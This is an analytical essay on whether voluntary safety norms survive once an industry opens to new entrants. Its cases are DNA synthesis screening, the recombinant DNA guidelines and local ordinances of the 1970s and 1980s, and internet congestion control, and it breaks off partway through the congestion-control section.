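# Do safety norms set by a few early firms persist once an industry opens up?

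## The question, and why new entrants might weaken a safety norm

A safety norm is a practice for preventing harm that firms or laboratories expect one another to follow, whether or not a law requires it. New technologies often acquire such norms early, while a handful of organisations do most of the work and their leaders know each other. Later the technology gets cheaper, other organisations take it up, and newcomers who never agreed to the norm soon outnumber those who did. The question is whether the norm persists after that and, if so, what sustains it.

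The trade in made-to-order DNA shows how large the change can be. A customer sends in a genetic sequence and receives the molecule, which is useful for medical research but also to someone trying to build a dangerous virus. In 2009 five firms with about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity agreed to screen both sequences and customers, according to their announcement (ATUM, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). Today more than 700 companies sell, resell or distribute custom DNA. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) lists 111 companies offering custom synthesis in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the 700 have screening that an outsider can identify.

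### Terms

*Founders* are the few laboratories or firms that set a norm while doing most of the activity, as the five firms did in 2009. An *entrant* is a laboratory or firm that takes up the activity after the norm is set. *Concentration*, the degree to which a few organisations account for most of an activity, was high in 2009.

*Coverage* is the share of an activity that follows the norm, counted either by output or by number of firms. The trade association that the five founded still represents the majority of world gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), so coverage may well be high by output but low by number of firms. (The 700 also include resellers, some of whom pass their orders to a manufacturer that screens.) Which count matters depends on the hazard. Someone who wants to avoid screening needs only one seller that does not screen, so the number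 of firms matters a good deal in that case. Output is the better measure where harm builds up from everybody's conduct, as with traffic on a network.

A norm *persists* if founders and most entrants still follow it at similar strictness. It *erodes* if firms weaken it because following it puts them at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. It is *revised on evidence* if firms relax or tighten it because knowledge of the risk has changed. A laboratory that gives up an expensive containment room because its rival works without one is eroding the norm. If it gives up the same room because years of experiments have shown the organisms to be harmless, it is revising the norm. The two can look identical from outside, and a firm under competitive pressure has an incentive to describe erosion as revision. The useful clues are whether new evidence about the hazard came before the change, and whether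 people with no money at stake agreed with the change.

A *free rider* benefits from trust or safety that others maintain, without contributing to it. A *sanction* is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as expulsion, lost funding, lost customers or a fine. *Observability* is how easily outsiders can tell whether a firm follows the norm; without it, they can't know whom to sanction. *Codification* turns a voluntary norm into a law, a funding condition or a purchasing requirement. In frontier AI, the development of the most capable AI models, a *safety framework* is a developer's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

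### A shared loss and a private cost

The economic argument for expecting safety norms to erode starts from the fact that an accident at one firm also costs other firms that had no part in it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident reduced the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 percent. They also cite earlier work on car recalls, in which General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled a car than the recalling firm did. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and accidents explain very little of their day-to-day movement, so these figures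 are better evidence that the spillover exists than of its exact size.

Suppose, then, that an accident at any one firm costs the whole industry an amount L, through lost sales, new rules and dearer insurance. Following the norm costs a firm c and lowers the chance that it causes an accident by d. Its compliance is therefore worth d × L to the industry. But a firm with a share s of the industry bears only s of the loss, so the firm's own gain is s × d × L. With nobody pushing, it complies only if

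c ≤ s × d × L.

For illustration, suppose all firms in an industry are equal, L is $500 million, d is one percentage point and c is $0.5 million.

| Number of equal firms | Share of each | Gain to a firm from complying | Cost to it | Complies unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Only just |
| 40 | 2.5% | $0.125 million | $0.5 million | No |

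In the industry of 40, a sanction or lost customers must cost a non-compliant firm at least $0.375 million before compliance pays. The hazard is the same in every row, and each firm that complies still spends $0.5 million to save the industry $5 million. But firms in the last row keep less of that benefit, so their managers could decline to comply without being more reckless than those in the first.

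Market shares in real industries are uneven, and the same calculation shows how this affects coverage. If five founders keep 16 percent of the market each, 40 entrants splitting the rest equally have 0.5 percent each. A founder gains $0.8 million by complying and continues to do so, while an entrant would gain only $25,000 and does not comply. The norm then covers 80 percent of output and 11 percent of firms.

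The argument leaves a lot out. It assumes that firms decide once, on money alone, and that the firm that had the accident bears only its share of the common loss. It also gives large and small firms the same cost and the same risk, although a firm with a fortieth of the market presumably screens fewer orders and has fewer chances to cause a disaster. The result still holds if both scale with size. If a firm with market share s pays s × C and lowers the chance of an accident by s × D, where C and D are the figures for the whole industry, the condition becomes s × C ≤ s × (s × D) × L. This simplifies to C ≤ s × D × L, which is still harder for a smaller firm to meet. If C and D are set so that the five-firm case comes out as before, a firm with a fortieth of the market pays $62,500 to gain $15,625. It recovers a quarter of its cost, as in the table.

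The result requires L to stay roughly fixed as the number of firms grows. Entry need not weaken the incentive to comply if it enlarges the industry instead of dividing it. If each of the 40 firms is as big as each of the original five, and an accident costs them $4 billion in total, then each firm bears $100 million and complies as before.

Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, model an industry in which each firm's loss depends on the total number of accidents, regardless of how many firms there are. Each further accident does more damage than the last, so a firm gains more from taking care when more of the others are careless. Depending on the cost of precaution, the industry settles with all, some, or none of the firms taking care, even though the firms are identical. A mixture of compliers and non-compliers can therefore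 be stable, and need not mean that a safety norm is collapsing.

The closest formal relative of the cost-and-share argument concerns apples. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, consider N growers who sell under one regional name to buyers who cannot tell whose fruit they are eating. The price p depends on a common reputation R, which drifts towards the average quality of everyone's produce at a speed k, the rate at which buyers learn. Each grower chooses its quality q, at cost c(q), to maximise its own profit over time, discounting future money at a rate r. The industry comes to rest where

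p′(R) = (1 + rN/k) × c′(q).

Here p′(R) is how much a little more reputation adds to the price, and c′(q) is how much a little more quality adds to the cost. If r/k is 0.1 (again an invented figure), the bracket equals 1.1 for a single grower, 1.5 for five and 5 for forty. Forty growers stop improving their apples when a further improvement would still add five times as much to the price as to the cost, so quality is lower when there are more firms.

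That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that growers are impatient; if r is zero, N drops out of the equation. The second, which Winfree and McCluskey stress, is that buyers cannot trace quality to a firm. If they could, a careful grower would keep the full return on its care. Winfree and McCluskey propose either an enforced minimum standard or a threat by the other growers to lower their own quality for a while whenever somebody cheats. Carrying out that threat would damage the reputation of the growers doing the punishing. The same difficulty appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, where contributors cannot punish free riders by withdrawing their own contributions without hurting themselves. For the same reason, five DNA firms could hardly discipline a sixth by ceasing to screen.

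### What might hold a norm in place anyway

The pessimistic view goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not act for a common interest unless their group is quite small or there is "coercion or some other special device" (quoted by Elinor Ostrom). Ostrom, a political scientist, spent much of her career showing that this was too gloomy. She documented fishing communities and users of forests and wells who governed a common resource themselves, provided they could negotiate rules, see who was keeping them and enforce them. *The Economics of Collective Brands* reaches a similar conclusion by theory. If a group can monitor its members perfectly and expel those who do not invest in quality, each member's incentive to invest rises with the size of the group, because membership of a bigger brand is worth more. A larger group is therefore a problem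 mainly where monitoring and expulsion are missing. Voluntary schemes without them also face what Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls adverse selection, in which the firms with most to hide have the most to gain from joining.

Many things can replace a special device, and the simplest is habit. A biologist trained to handle every culture in a certain way does not recalculate s × d × L each time, and keeps the practice after changing employers. Habit should protect a norm best when entrants hire from the founding firms, and least when the entrants come from another trade or country.

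Tools can make sanctions unnecessary by lowering the cost c. In the 40-firm example, c would have to fall from $0.5 million to $0.125 million. Something similar has happened in DNA synthesis, where AEI credits low-cost tools, several of them free and open-source, with helping screening to spread. A default built into software that everyone already uses goes further, because an entrant has to spend effort to break the norm.

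Buyers can add the missing $0.375 million by buying elsewhere. For example, the United States' 2024 framework on DNA screening expected federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, as Namdeo and Ameneiros describe, though an executive order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. Insurers could do the same through their premiums, but only if they can tell careful firms from careless ones. Barnett and King recount that after Bhopal, underwriters shied away from anything associated with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. Insurance that doesn't distinguish between firms in this way increases L without rewarding compliance.

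Liability works by making the firm at fault pay more than its share. In the example, a firm with a fortieth of the market would comply if it owed a further $37.5 million in damages for its own accident, since one percent of that is the missing $0.375 million. But a small entrant may not have $37.5 million, and damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it don't deter it any further. Baniak and Grajzl therefore assume that expected liability is less than the harm done, and add that some victims never sue.

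The remaining option is law, which the founding firms often welcome. A firm already paying the cost c has little to lose from a rule that makes its rivals pay it too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list industry support as one reason mandatory DNA screening has gained political ground in the United States. They also expect that a rule governing access to the American market could spread screening abroad. A law may still leave gaps, since it binds only the firms within its reach.

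### What scholars have concluded from earlier technologies

Historians tend to doubt that experts can manage this alone. In *We've Been Here Before*, a survey of nuclear secrecy, biotechnology and forensic science, Aidinoff and Kaiser start by writing that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough" to earn public trust. In their conclusion, they change "never" to "rarely (if ever)" and emphasize technologies that have left the laboratory.

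Their nuclear example is a norm that failed almost at once. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would build a bomb. Some refused. Szilard then proposed that journals register papers and hold them back, but this too depended on goodwill and could not be enforced. Soviet physicists also noticed that an American journal was publishing fewer fission papers, and took this as confirmation that the subject had military importance. The research community was tiny by later standards, so a small community does not guarantee compliance.

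Expert scepticism about the polygraph, or lie detector, made little difference outside the courts. American judges kept polygraph results out of trials from the 1920s on, and scientific reviews repeatedly found the evidence for the machine weak. But the restraint applied only to evidence given in court, and most polygraph use was elsewhere. A 1983 congressional study estimated that employers outside the federal government ran more than a million tests a year.

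Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that oversight must include people outside the research community and that reviews must be repeated as the technology changes. Their conclusion is about whether self-policing is sufficient, not whether it lasts. A norm could persist for decades and still be too weak, or it could disappear because a better law replaced it.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, puts more weight on what norms can achieve early. It compares four technologies and finds that governance worked where the people involved sustained a consensus on norms and failed where that consensus lapsed.

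| Technology | Barriers to entry | Physical assets one can control | What became of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | High | Yes | States kept control; ten have acquired weapons, where President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| The internet | Falling over time | Yes | Engineers still set standards through an open, collaborative process |
| Encryption | Low | No | An agreement of about 1979 on security review of research fell apart as commercial use grew |
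| Genetic engineering | Low | Yes | Scientists observed a pause on some experiments in the 1970s; in 2018 one researcher ignored calls for a pause on editing human embryos |

In the internet row, barriers to entry fell and the norm survived, which counts against any simple rule that entrants destroy norms. It is weaker evidence about safety norms, because the norm was openness, and a firm that ignores common standards mostly harms itself by failing to connect. The encryption agreement is also an imperfect comparison, because it was a bargain between a spy agency and academics rather than a rule that a group of firms set for itself.

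Genetic engineering is a closer match. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1970s pause to a relatively small community that shared norms and faced a narrow technical question. The later debate over embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical disagreement. The larger group could explain the different outcome, but so could the money or the ethical disagreement, and two cases are too few to separate them. Vermeer also chose the four technologies largely because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. That is a sensible way to choose cases when advising policymakers, but it produces a poor historical sample.

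Better evidence has to come from industries where researchers can track the same norm before and after new firms entered. What that evidence shows depends first on who was bound by the norm. A firm that never accepted a norm cannot show that it eroded, and a norm that only ever bound academics may reveal little about companies. It also depends on who entered. Forty small firms that divide up a market face different incentives from two large firms that double it, and former employees of the founding firms bring different habits from outsiders. Finally, it depends on whether researchers measured how much of the output followed the norm, how many of the firms did, or only how many had signed.

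## Recombinant DNA: from a few university laboratories to a biotechnology industry

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined together from different organisms. They usually start with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome. They cut the loop open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from another species, and put the altered loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972, according to Talbot's history, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Talbot was an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Within a decade, researchers had bacteria making insulin and growth hormone.

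Scientists feared that recombinant DNA might cause a new kind of infection. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into the bacterium *E. coli*. Laboratories everywhere used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy that followed, recounts these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

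By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown that plasmids were easy to splice, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg gathered six colleagues for a one-day meeting. In July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.

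Nobody could enforce this moratorium, yet Fredrickson writes that the scientists did stop. The short pause and the small size of the field probably helped. Academic science is also easier to observe than most industries, where a company can profit from an experiment it never publishes. A researcher gets credit for a discovery only by publishing it with the evidence, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to disclose the violation to benefit from it.

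In February 1975 about 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Berg chose the guest list. Lawyers at the meeting warned that federal agencies would step in if the scientists failed to agree (Huzair 2020, *Risk and regulatory culture*). The scientists agreed to recommend that most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

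### Who had to follow the rules

NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed Guidelines, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976. The Guidelines banned some experiments and required physical and biological containment for the rest. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory. A P1 laboratory was much like one in any hospital. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory, and in P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relies on organisms that would probably die if they got out. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, they had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile, and send NIH data on how well it survived.

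A Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised NIH on the rules. It began with 14 members, all scientists. By 1978 it had grown to 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university also had an institutional biosafety committee to oversee its laboratories. From 1978, each of these committees needed at least two members from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

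The NIH Guidelines elaborated the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, but they were also meant to shore them up. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the former NIH director, explains that NIH issued the Guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement that the law seemed to demand, partly because the agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". That was only sixteen months after the conference, when there was still very little commercial work. Fredrickson was defending a decision to skip a procedure and gives no examples, so this account should be treated with caution. But if the account is right, the norm had begun to weaken among the founders before many companies arrived.

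Unlike the Asilomar scientists, NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money. Its 1976 Guidelines were not law, but a university that broke them could lose its grants, and the other federal agencies that funded the research soon adopted the same rules. The Guidelines did not cover a company working with its own money, and such a company had no grant to lose.

### Companies and the voluntary programme

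A committee of federal agencies recommended in 1977 that Congress extend the rules to industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, by Talbot's count. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one proposal would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks. One bill in each house got through full committee, but none reached the floor.

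Scientists did much to stop the legislation. University biologists were already paying for safety, but they weren't competing with drug companies for customers, so they lacked the commercial motive that founders might have for wanting a law that makes rivals pay too. The bills would also have added penalties to rules that the biologists already found irksome. Supporters of legislation disagreed about whether towns should be allowed to set stricter rules than the federal ones. Fredrickson, whose staff had helped to draft the mildest version, ended up hoping that nobody would revive the idea.

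NIH instead opened a voluntary compliance programme in January 1980. A company could register its experiments, ask what the rules meant, have NIH certify new combinations of bacterium and plasmid, and submit the membership of its own biosafety committee. NIH promised to protect trade secrets, though Fredrickson acknowledged limits on its power to do so. Some threat of legislation remained. A bill that Senator Stevenson introduced that January, which did not pass, would have made companies notify the government of their genetic engineering work, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress.

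The rule that mattered most to manufacturers limited cultures to 10 litres. University research seldom needed more, but a pilot plant needed at least ten times as much and a drug factory needed thousands of litres. Companies that did not take NIH money could have ignored the limit, but they pressed for exemptions, which suggests that they valued NIH's approval. In January 1980, opponents told the health secretary that industrial self-policing had never worked. They wanted compulsory rules, and no exemptions until somebody had tested what happens when large quantities of engineered bacteria go down the drain.

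The evidence on whether companies policed themselves is thin. Johnson reported in 1982 that "most industries" had decided to comply, without giving a count, and Talbot wrote that many companies had submitted information to NIH. These statements give a rough idea of how many firms took part, but not of how much of their output followed the rules. Registering an experiment is also easier than following the rules every day. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* makes the stronger claim that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to obey. That is hard to reconcile with Talbot and Johnson, who describe industry's compliance as voluntary. The Food and Drug Administration had announced in December 1978 only that it intended to propose regulations.

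In one well-documented accident, in June 1982, a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen in Cambridge, Massachusetts, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes Biogen's president sampling water from the sewers and answering pointed questions from city officials. At the time, the firm was asking the city to let it grow bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous. The accident came to light in a city that was paying unusually close attention, so it doesn't show how often such accidents happened in places with no rules and no inquisitive officials.

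The federal rules bound only grantees, which soon left out most of the field. Scheffler puts commercial applications at 95 percent or more of the technique's use within a few years. If so, the rules covered perhaps a twentieth of the field by output, even if every university in the country obeyed them. Whatever restrained the rest had to come from companies' own choices or from some other authority.

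### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Some towns regulated recombinant DNA research themselves. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings, and the city council suspended work while a board of residents studied the matter. The members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The council adopted their recommendations in early 1977. It made the NIH Guidelines compulsory in the city, banned work that needed P4 containment and set up a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to supervise the universities' committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city also required safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on those committees.

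Some of the scientists who had argued for restraint disliked having it imposed on them. David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, wrote to MIT's provost that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that the city forbade research that NIH allowed.

At first, companies looked for places with laxer rules. In California, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed, hoping the town would not enforce them. Biogen began with a headquarters in Switzerland and laboratories in several countries, partly so that no single government could delay its work. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and Biogen co-founder, took some crucial experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared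 that the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would delay them.

In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. Its scientific advisers wanted to be next to Harvard and MIT, and managers who looked at nearby towns found no suitable site in one and nervous officials in another. Cambridge's rules were stricter, but the city had already argued over recombinant DNA. Biogen's application also revealed that the rules no longer existed. Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about the same research, describes how the city had left them out of its annually published bylaws and how Biogen's officials reminded it to put them back.

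Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but it resisted an annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and feared that "the rug could be pulled out from underneath" it. The revised ordinance of April 1981 instead required an annual inspection and set a separate procedure for large-scale work. The council passed it by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

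Another firm, the Genetics Institute, learned the value of settled rules by first trying two cities that had no ordinance. In Somerville, next to Cambridge, two hundred residents came to discuss the proposed laboratory, and the aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to ban the research. In Boston, the company met hundreds more residents and a councillor with a draft law. It opened a laboratory there, but in 1982 it settled in Cambridge. By then even Vellucci had changed his mind. He told the firm's chief executive in private that he was "going to roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city.

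The deeper reason firms wanted regulation was that it helped them finance their laboratories. Biotechnology investors preferred to pay for scientists rather than buildings, so firms needed ordinary construction loans. Laboratory space could cost four times as much as offices and was hard to convert to other uses, and bankers had little idea how to value an undiscovered drug. "Banks will lend money to a pizzeria that has positive cash flow," the finance director of one Cambridge company complained in 1992. If local opposition stopped construction, a bank could be left with a half-finished laboratory as its security. Lenders and landlords therefore asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a firm had been through the approval process.

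A permit of this kind gives a small firm a stronger incentive to follow the safety rules. Most of the benefit of avoiding an accident goes to other firms, whereas a loan goes only to the firm that qualifies for it. The bankers rewarded firms for following the rules and penalized them for lacking a permit, though they had no particular interest in biosafety.

Ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, and most of the later pressure for them came from business. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade association, offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. From 2009 it rated towns from "bronze" to "platinum" on their readiness for biotechnology, and the clearest way to earn platinum was to adopt an ordinance like Cambridge's. These rules may not have been very demanding. The association's model gave decisions to a town's board of health instead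 of public hearings, on terms that suited companies. The ordinances were also based on the NIH Guidelines, so they presumably became easier to meet whenever NIH relaxed its requirements.

Scheffler's argument is persuasive for Boston, where the files show executives comparing towns, but it doesn't show that companies generally prefer regulated places. Biogen and the Genetics Institute had a strong reason to be near Harvard and MIT regardless of local rules, and a 1990 survey found that two-thirds of companies worried such rules would be an obstacle. California's firms went where rules were lighter, and the industry flourished there too.

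### Britain's workplace approach

Britain's rules on recombinant DNA reached industry more directly because they grew out of workplace safety law. In 1973 a technician at a London research institute caught smallpox, and two people visiting another patient in her hospital ward caught it from her and died. The following year Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, which extended to universities the kind of protection that already applied to factories. The United States, by contrast, had rules for universities but could not extend them to companies.

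Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group began work in December 1976, advising laboratories on the precautions each experiment needed. Huzair lists its members as eight scientific and medical experts, four representatives of the public interest, four trade unionists, two people from industry and one from the universities. The unions were included because laboratory staff were the people most likely to be infected. The group met behind closed doors, and one professor compared its openness to that of a papal conclave. Public controversy was much milder than in America.

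Neither the law nor the unions guaranteed good practice. In 1978 smallpox escaped again, this time at the University of Birmingham, and killed a medical photographer. An inquiry found that the laboratory had failed in numerous ways to comply with the voluntary standards set by the government's advisory group on dangerous pathogens. The group had approved the laboratory for smallpox work two years earlier. The case didn't involve recombinant DNA, but it is a reason to be less optimistic about safety in the 1970s, because this was an established university laboratory with no commercial competitors, working with an organism that everybody knew to be deadly.

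### Why the rules loosened

NIH began to relax its Guidelines within three years, and by 1982 little remained of the original restrictions on the most common experiments.

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for experiments in general, exempted those it judged least hazardous, and added a procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12; many researchers using it now had to notify only their local committee |
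| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more host organisms and again cut notification |
| July 1981 | Exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the rules compulsory for grantees and kept prior review for certain experiments, after rejecting a plan to make everything voluntary |

The January 1980 and July 1981 changes mattered most because about 80 percent of all studies used E. coli K-12. By August 1982 many more classes of experiment were exempt than in 1978, and those still covered generally needed less containment.

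On the face of it, NIH relaxed the rules in response to evidence. In June 1977, eighteen months before the first relaxation, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the original rules had not consulted enough specialists in infectious disease, who would have told them how unlikely an epidemic was. NIH also sent the draft of the 1978 revision to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing, and some critics won procedural safeguards.

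Huzair takes a less flattering reading from the historian Susan Wright: once scientists saw that they could block legislation, they pushed with industry's support to undo the controls, and the official position shifted from containing an unknown hazard to denying that any extraordinary hazard existed. The dates give this some support. NIH proposed its formal programme for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after the first relaxation, and held a workshop on risk assessment three months after the second. Critics also found some early experiments alarming, because engineered bacteria had survived for days in sewage and viral DNA had caused infections in mice. Representatives of the local biosafety committees, which belonged to the institutions that had to follow the rules, requested the 1981 exemption.

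Competition between countries is easier to see in Britain. Industry there wanted the same rules as in America, and scientists feared that tougher ones would bring delay and expense. A new chairman took over the advisory group in January 1979 and refused the unions time to consult their members. By March the group's criteria were very close to NIH's. In 1984 the government replaced the group with a committee that had seats for employers and employees but none for public interest groups. The risk from K-12 was the same in both countries, so if the Falmouth experts were right, Britain copied a sensible decision, although its partly commercial motive makes the change look like an erosion of safety norms.

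For the everyday experiments with K-12, the case for revision on evidence seems to me the stronger one by some distance.

The later record supports the earlier expert consensus. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard, and the National Library of Medicine counted three decades without a new epidemic pathogen. Most of this work has been exempt since 1981, which makes the record stronger evidence than it would be if the work had been done under strict containment.

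The 1982 vote is also hard to explain by pressure alone. Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, had proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory for grantees, even though Baltimore was a Nobel laureate and many of the committee's members were scientists.

Large-scale production is a harder case. The Falmouth consensus concerned the K-12 strain itself, so it offered some reassurance at any volume. But opponents had asked for tests of industrial waste and of workers' exposure to hormones and other active proteins, and the strain's harmlessness doesn't answer those questions. Commercial demand for large-scale production came first and clearly drove the timetable.

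Much of the impatience with the NIH Guidelines came from universities. Researchers resented having to get NIH's approval for every change to a project, and they were racing each other to publish. Companies also stood to gain from looser rules, especially where a town had made the Guidelines law, but unlike university researchers, they didn't have grants that depended on compliance. The loosening is therefore hard to blame on companies entering the field.

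### The position in 2026

The Guidelines still apply to institutions that take NIH money, but not to companies that take none. An edition in the Federal Register (1994) had a section on voluntary compliance, much as the Guidelines did in 1980. A private firm may have to satisfy a local ordinance, a landlord or the regulator of its product, so its obligations depend a good deal on where it is and what it makes.

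In its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, NIH proposes to replace the Guidelines with a policy that would cover biomedical laboratory research on human pathogens, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified organisms. The existing rules apply to a harmless bacterium with a foreign gene but not to a dangerous unmodified one. An institution that receives any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, whoever pays for it, and could lose funding if it did not.

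The draft loosens some requirements and tightens others. According to a table in NIH (2026) comparing the two sets of rules, one or a few members of a biosafety committee could approve specified lower-risk experiments without the full committee. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants. Local committees could lower containment for moderately hazardous organisms, but a first request to lower it for the most dangerous ones would still go to NIH. Institutions would, however, have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including those on minor incidents that they need not report to NIH.

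That last change would make compliance easier for outsiders to observe. It follows a smaller step in the same direction in 2025, when NIH told institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings from June of that year, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). None of this applies to a company that has no NIH funding and does not choose to take part.

Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the autumn, to take effect six months after publication. The draft encourages everyone it does not cover to follow the same principles. NIH also asked the public how to get institutions it does not fund to comply voluntarily, the problem Congress left it with in 1977.

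## Congestion control on the internet

NIH could withhold a grant from a university that broke its rules. Nobody has comparable power over the computers that share the internet, yet since the late 1980s most of them have followed a norm against overloading it. They use congestion control, a method by which a sending computer works out how fast it can transmit without overloading the network.

### Congestion collapse and the 1988 remedy

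Data crosses the internet in packets, typically of up to 1,500 bytes, which routers pass from one link to the next. When packets reach a router faster than it can send them on, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the router discards the excess. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends any that are not acknowledged.

Resending missing packets makes delivery reliable, but it can also overload the network. If senders respond to a full queue by resending the missing packets at the same speed, the copies compete with new data for the same space. Senders that resend too soon also duplicate packets that are still waiting in the queue, so the network carries the same data twice. Eventually every link is busy and hardly any useful data arrives, a condition known as congestion collapse.

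The internet had the first of a series of congestion collapses in October 1986. Jacobson recalls in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that traffic between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. He and a colleague, Mike Karels, traced the fault to Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, and rewrote its version of TCP, the software that sends data and checks that it arrives.

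Their remedy gives each sender a window, which is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. A new connection starts with a window of one packet. Each acknowledgement adds one more, so the window doubles with every round trip. As the sender approaches the level at which it last ran into trouble, it becomes cautious and adds only one packet per round trip. When a packet goes missing, the sender assumes that a queue has overflowed somewhere, halves its window and goes back to adding one packet per round trip. (In the 1988 version the sender first dropped to a single packet and climbed quickly back to half its old window. A successor called Reno usually skips that detour.)

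A sender also needs to increase its window. The textbook chapter *TCP Congestion Control* points out that only ever reducing it would be too conservative, because the sender could never use capacity that others had freed.

Together the two steps also even out the shares. Suppose two connections use a link with room for 100 packets, and one has 80 in transit while the other has 20. The queue overflows and both halve, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. After the next overflow and recovery they stand at 57.5 and 42.5. The gap halves each time, without any communication between the senders. The example assumes that both connections have the same round-trip time, lose packets at every overflow and follow the same rule. Huston (2024) attaches the last of these conditions to his account, in *Bytes from IETF 120*, of how connections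 came to share links about equally.

### What a sender gains by ignoring the norm

Nothing forces a sender to meet that condition. Congestion control runs on the sender's own machine, where the owner can replace the software, and no authority fines or disconnects a sender that refuses to slow down. A sender that slows down takes longer to transmit its data, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. In the cost-and-share argument, one sender among millions has a share *s* of practically zero.

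Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997), in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, modelled the speed of a sender that follows the norm. In its usual approximate form, the result is

rate = (packet size / round-trip time) × 1.22 / √(loss rate).

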